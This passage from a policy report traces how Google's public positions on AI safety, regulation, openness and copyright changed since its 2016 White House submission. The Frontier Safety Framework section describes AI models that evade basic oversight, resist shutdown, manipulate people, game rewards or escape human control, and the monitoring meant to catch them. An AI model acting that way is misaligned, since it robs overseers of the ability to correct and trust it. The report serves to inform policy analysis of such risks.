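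No footnote in the report's chapters on regulation, research, safety or international policy cites Google's letter. The only responses those chapters cite are from Human Rights Watch and DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, both in a note on autonomous weapons. Google's researchers had a much clearer influence. Dario Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June, before Google sent its letter, and several other speakers there referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The report would very likely have included the paper even if Google had never written to OSTP.

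### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, two weeks before the report came out, Google, DeepMind, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. It was the closest equivalent to the self-regulatory body in Google's letter. The founders said it would support research, develop best practices and inform the public, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. Greg Corrado, who had signed Google's letter, joined its board. Terah Lyons, who had handled the responses at OSTP, became its first executive director in 2017.

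The Partnership grew to include universities, news organisations and campaign groups. In 2019 it examined risk scores of the kind ProPublica had investigated. It set out ten requirements that courts should weigh before using such scores, and judged that most were unmet. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, and in 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large AI models safely.

However, the Partnership has no power to inspect or fine companies that ignore its voluntary guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its member companies. Access Now was only one member, and quieter effects would be hard for an outsider to detect. But Google had told OSTP that self-regulatory bodies would help to develop "appropriate safeguards", and the Partnership could only recommend them.

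## How have Google's positions changed since 2016?

Google has made many public statements about AI since 2016, for different purposes. It wrote the submission, which is under 2,000 words, to answer the White House's questions. It published its AI Principles in 2018 in response to a staff revolt, and it proposed a new regulator in a June 2026 policy paper. Some differences between these documents reflect their purposes more than a change of mind, but Google's views on safety and regulation have changed considerably. Its view of openness has narrowed, and its legal position on copyright has hardly changed.

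### Weapons and surveillance

Google's 2016 submission did not mention weapons. Two years later, its employees forced the company to address the subject because it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

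On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles. They set seven objectives and named four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

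The weapons pledge allowed other military work, and Google said it would continue to help with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" but promised to adapt its approach as it learned.

In August 2021, Google (2021) told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, that its AI principles listed four applications "that we will never pursue". Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims. Human Rights Watch objected that the reversal showed why voluntary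 principles can't replace binding law.

The explanation fits the weapons pledge better than the surveillance one. A company might decide that democracies need its help with defence, but the 2018 pledge had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms. The revised principles still say that oversight and due diligence should secure respect for international law and human rights. But without the list of pledges, employees and outsiders have much less to judge a particular project by. The principles served the same purpose before and after the revision, so this was a real change of policy.

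### From accidents to severe risks

The 2018 principles described safety much as Google had in 2016, as avoiding "unintended results that create risks of harm". Google's view of discrimination had begun to change. Its 2016 letter to OSTP relied on better data and better tools to address it. In June 2019, Google told NIST that there is "no standard definition of fairness" and asked whether a lender should approve two groups at the same rate if they repay at different rates (Google, 2019). The COMPAS dispute arose from the same difficulty, which Google had missed in 2016.

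The larger change came on 17 May 2024, when Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists three later versions. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its weapons pledge, followed by 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), relies on thresholds called critical capability levels. Google sets each threshold by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google also recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because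 anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. The security levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organisation, except for "2+", which Google added.

| Area | A model reaches the level when it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
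| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | Case by case |

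There is also a tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" in these areas. Each critical level has an alert threshold, meant to trigger early enough that a model won't reach the level unnoticed between full assessments. If a model triggers the cyber alert, for example, Google examines how close it is to the critical level. If the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. If the model has reached the level, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse. It tests whether attackers can get around them and writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the model is released. For AI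 research and stealth, the review also covers high-risk uses inside Google, because a model that escapes human control could do damage before it is released.

Google keeps a good deal of discretion. In judging the risk of misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little danger. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer does the same, the least careful one sets the standard. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that some of its measures will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. It also says only that it will "aim to" inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard,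 but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds "limited external accountability". The criticism seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph about internal reviews.

Google would probably have called some of these risks speculative in 2016. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) highlighted the shutdown risk in version 3.0, and MIRI had asked OSTP for research on that risk nine years earlier. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company now runs studies with human participants to measure how well models can manipulate people.

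Researchers at Google DeepMind explained their reasoning more fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what the 2016 report called General AI, was plausible by 2030. They sorted the risks into misuse, misalignment (a model knowingly acts against its developers' wishes), mistakes, and structural risks that no single actor causes. They concentrated on the first two. To prevent misuse, they proposed using security, restricted access and monitoring to keep dangerous abilities away from the wrong people.

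They wanted two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should first try to train a model that shares their aims, using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone. They should then monitor and restrict the model as if the training had failed. The first line continues the work on scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The second is new, because that paper's example, a cleaning robot, would not hide its intentions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that AGI is too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. The Frontier Safety Framework, which refers readers to the AGI paper for possible safeguards, partly avoids this objection because its thresholds describe particular abilities and so don't require a definition of AGI.

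The framework now affects model releases. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research were becoming automated. It also has a section on specification gaming, or reward hacking.

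In 2016, Google argued that present research questions should come before hypothetical ones. The framework doesn't follow that order, because it sets thresholds for abilities that Google's models don't yet have and plans the response in advance. This may not be entirely a change of view, since the technology has changed too, and Google could fairly say that it is applying the same engineering approach to more dangerous systems.

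### From existing agencies to a new regulator

For several years after 2016, Google told federal bodies roughly what it had told OSTP. In March 2020, Google (2020) wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, that there was "no reasonable or practical 'one-size-fits-all' approach", almost the same phrase it had used in its 2016 letter. Each set of comments answered a different question, which explains some of the differences between them.

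| Date | What the government was preparing | What Google wanted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | A plan for technical standards | General standards for ideas such as explainability, with other bodies deciding how much each use needs |
| March 2020 | Guidance for agencies that regulate AI | Existing rules as a starting point, and alternatives to regulation |
| August 2021 | A voluntary framework for managing risk | Self-regulation and co-regulation within the limits set by sector rules |
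| March 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan | One national framework for frontier models, overriding state rules |

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in the *Financial Times* in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Google's comments to the Office of Management and Budget two months later cite his article and show a modest change in position. Google now accepted that governments might sometimes need to "create new regulatory frameworks". It also warned that hampering AI unnecessarily was one of the biggest risks, and it asked agencies to try pilot programmes before regulating on the basis of "speculative" forecasts. It argued that agencies should compare AI with the alternative. For example, a drone that inspects wind turbines carries some risk, but so does sending a person hundreds of feet up to do the job.

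Google's policy agenda of May 2023 listed security alongside economic opportunity and responsibility. In comments to the Commerce Department the next month, Google still opposed a "Department of AI" and suggested that a central body such as NIST advise the sector regulators. By 2025 Google was citing national security as a reason for federal control, and it told the White House that a patchwork of state rules on frontier models would hold back American developers. The administration agreed, and an executive order in December 2025 directed officials to draft a framework that would override conflicting state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

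The biggest departure from 2016 is Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026. Google still wants existing law to govern everyday AI, on the principle that whatever is illegal without AI is illegal with it. But it now also asks for some specific federal mandates, which would require chatbots to remind children that they are not people and AI services to mark the media they generate. The paper also discusses jobs, which Google left out in 2016, and suggests stronger unemployment insurance if evidence shows that AI is putting people out of work.

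For the most capable models, Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It would most closely resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American brokers under a government regulator. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model could count as frontier if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, until experts replaced that threshold with a measure of what models can do. Each member would publish a safety framework like Google's own and, before a major release, attest that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors would check compliance once a year, and could test the models directly once common standards existed.

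This proposal answers much of what Google left open in 2016 about self-regulatory bodies. It also covers part of the gap that Columbus Research described to OSTP, since a FARO would look at a model before anyone put it to a specific use. Google now also thinks developers should notify the government about models that advance the state of the art in sensitive security fields, and give it early access to them. That goes further than the progress reports the National Science and Technology Council requested in 2016.

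The early stages look weak, however. Auditors would check each company against its own promises, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Companies could respond to an audit before the auditors finished the report, and the report would then go to the FARO confidentially. Industry representatives would share the board with independent directors. Google says the body should enforce standards but does not name a penalty.

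Hassabis made a similar case in July 2026. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes his proposed body, which would review frontier models before release and coordinate the industry's response if serious risks emerged. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States but disagreed about Washington's role.

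By September the government's role was in doubt. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body by early 2027 "without government oversight". Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that this plan was also modeled on FINRA. But a government agency supervises FINRA and can veto its rules, and Google's June paper had presented this oversight as part of the design. Without government oversight, the new body would be closer to the Partnership on AI with stricter standards. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argues against relying on such arrangements in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Google may see the body as a first step while Congress decides. That would be better than waiting, provided the companies still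 want a supervisor once the body exists.

The June 2026 paper is milder on state law than the 2025 comments. Google says it has supported some state laws, including ones that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. Google has also been active in the states. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

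Google did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, and Google is on neither list. The developers that signed promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to build in ways to shut models down, even during training. Google asks for disclosure and outside audits in its own paper, so the fact that it didn't sign doesn't show that it opposes the substance of the Call. But the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations, and Google wants audit reports kept confidential. Google would also prefer an American body whose approval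 other countries accept automatically.

### Open research

In 2016 Google made preserving open research norms the first of its three priorities. As evidence, it cited its published research and TensorFlow, which it had made free for anyone to use and modify in 2015.

Google began qualifying this position before it had much commercial reason to. In its 2020 comments, it recommended that researchers weigh possible harms before they publish. For example, a team that had built an unusually accurate lip-reading system should consider both its value to people with hearing impairments and its use for covert surveillance. Google still wanted people to share AI knowledge, but "responsibly" and "where practicable". In 2021, it told NIST that access to AI technology and research should not be reserved for those with the most resources.

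The later restrictions seem to have had a different motive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release findings that competitors could exploit or that showed its Gemini models in a bad light. Google DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. Both accounts may be true, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers a year and still withhold the few that matter most to its rivals. The Council had warned in 2016 that competition might have this effect.

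Google now releases the weights of some models but not others. Google DeepMind offers Gemini as a service without giving users the weights, and lists a separate family, Gemma, under "Open models", whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google may release the weights even of a model that has reached a critical capability level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

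This change is partly due to a difference in what Google has to share. TensorFlow is a tool for building models, so publishing it didn't give anyone a finished system. Publishing a frontier model's weights does, and Google can't recall them once they are public. This is a good safety argument for keeping some weights closed, but a much weaker one for delaying papers, and weaker still when the purpose is to protect a product's reputation.

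### Copyright

Google's legal position on copyright has changed the least of the four. In 2016 it asked American diplomats to promote flexible copyright exceptions abroad. In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, Google defended fair use and similar exceptions for text and data mining. It argued that these exceptions let developers train on public material without long and unpredictable negotiations with the owners. The June 2026 paper takes the same position, and compares training on public web pages to an art student "taking inspiration from walking through a gallery".

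Circumstances had changed by then. Google's main examples in 2016 were services such as translation and photo search, which seldom compete with the works they learn from. Generative models can produce text and images that compete with those works, and authors and artists had taken Google and other developers to court. Google had asked in 2016 for help spreading an American exception abroad, and it was now defending that exception at home.

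Google has made some practical concessions. Website owners can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of model training. Google pays for some specialised, non-public material and is testing ways to work with sites whose content improves its models' answers. It wants the law to focus on outputs, so that a copyright owner would object to a particular image or passage that copied a work and have it taken down. It opposes automatic filters for material that is "too similar" to an earlier work.

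The gallery comparison has some merit, since copyright has never stopped anyone from learning a style. But an art student can't produce millions of pictures a day for other people, and the scale of the competition is much of what worries artists. Also, only whoever runs a website can opt out, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site has to rely on the newspaper to do it.
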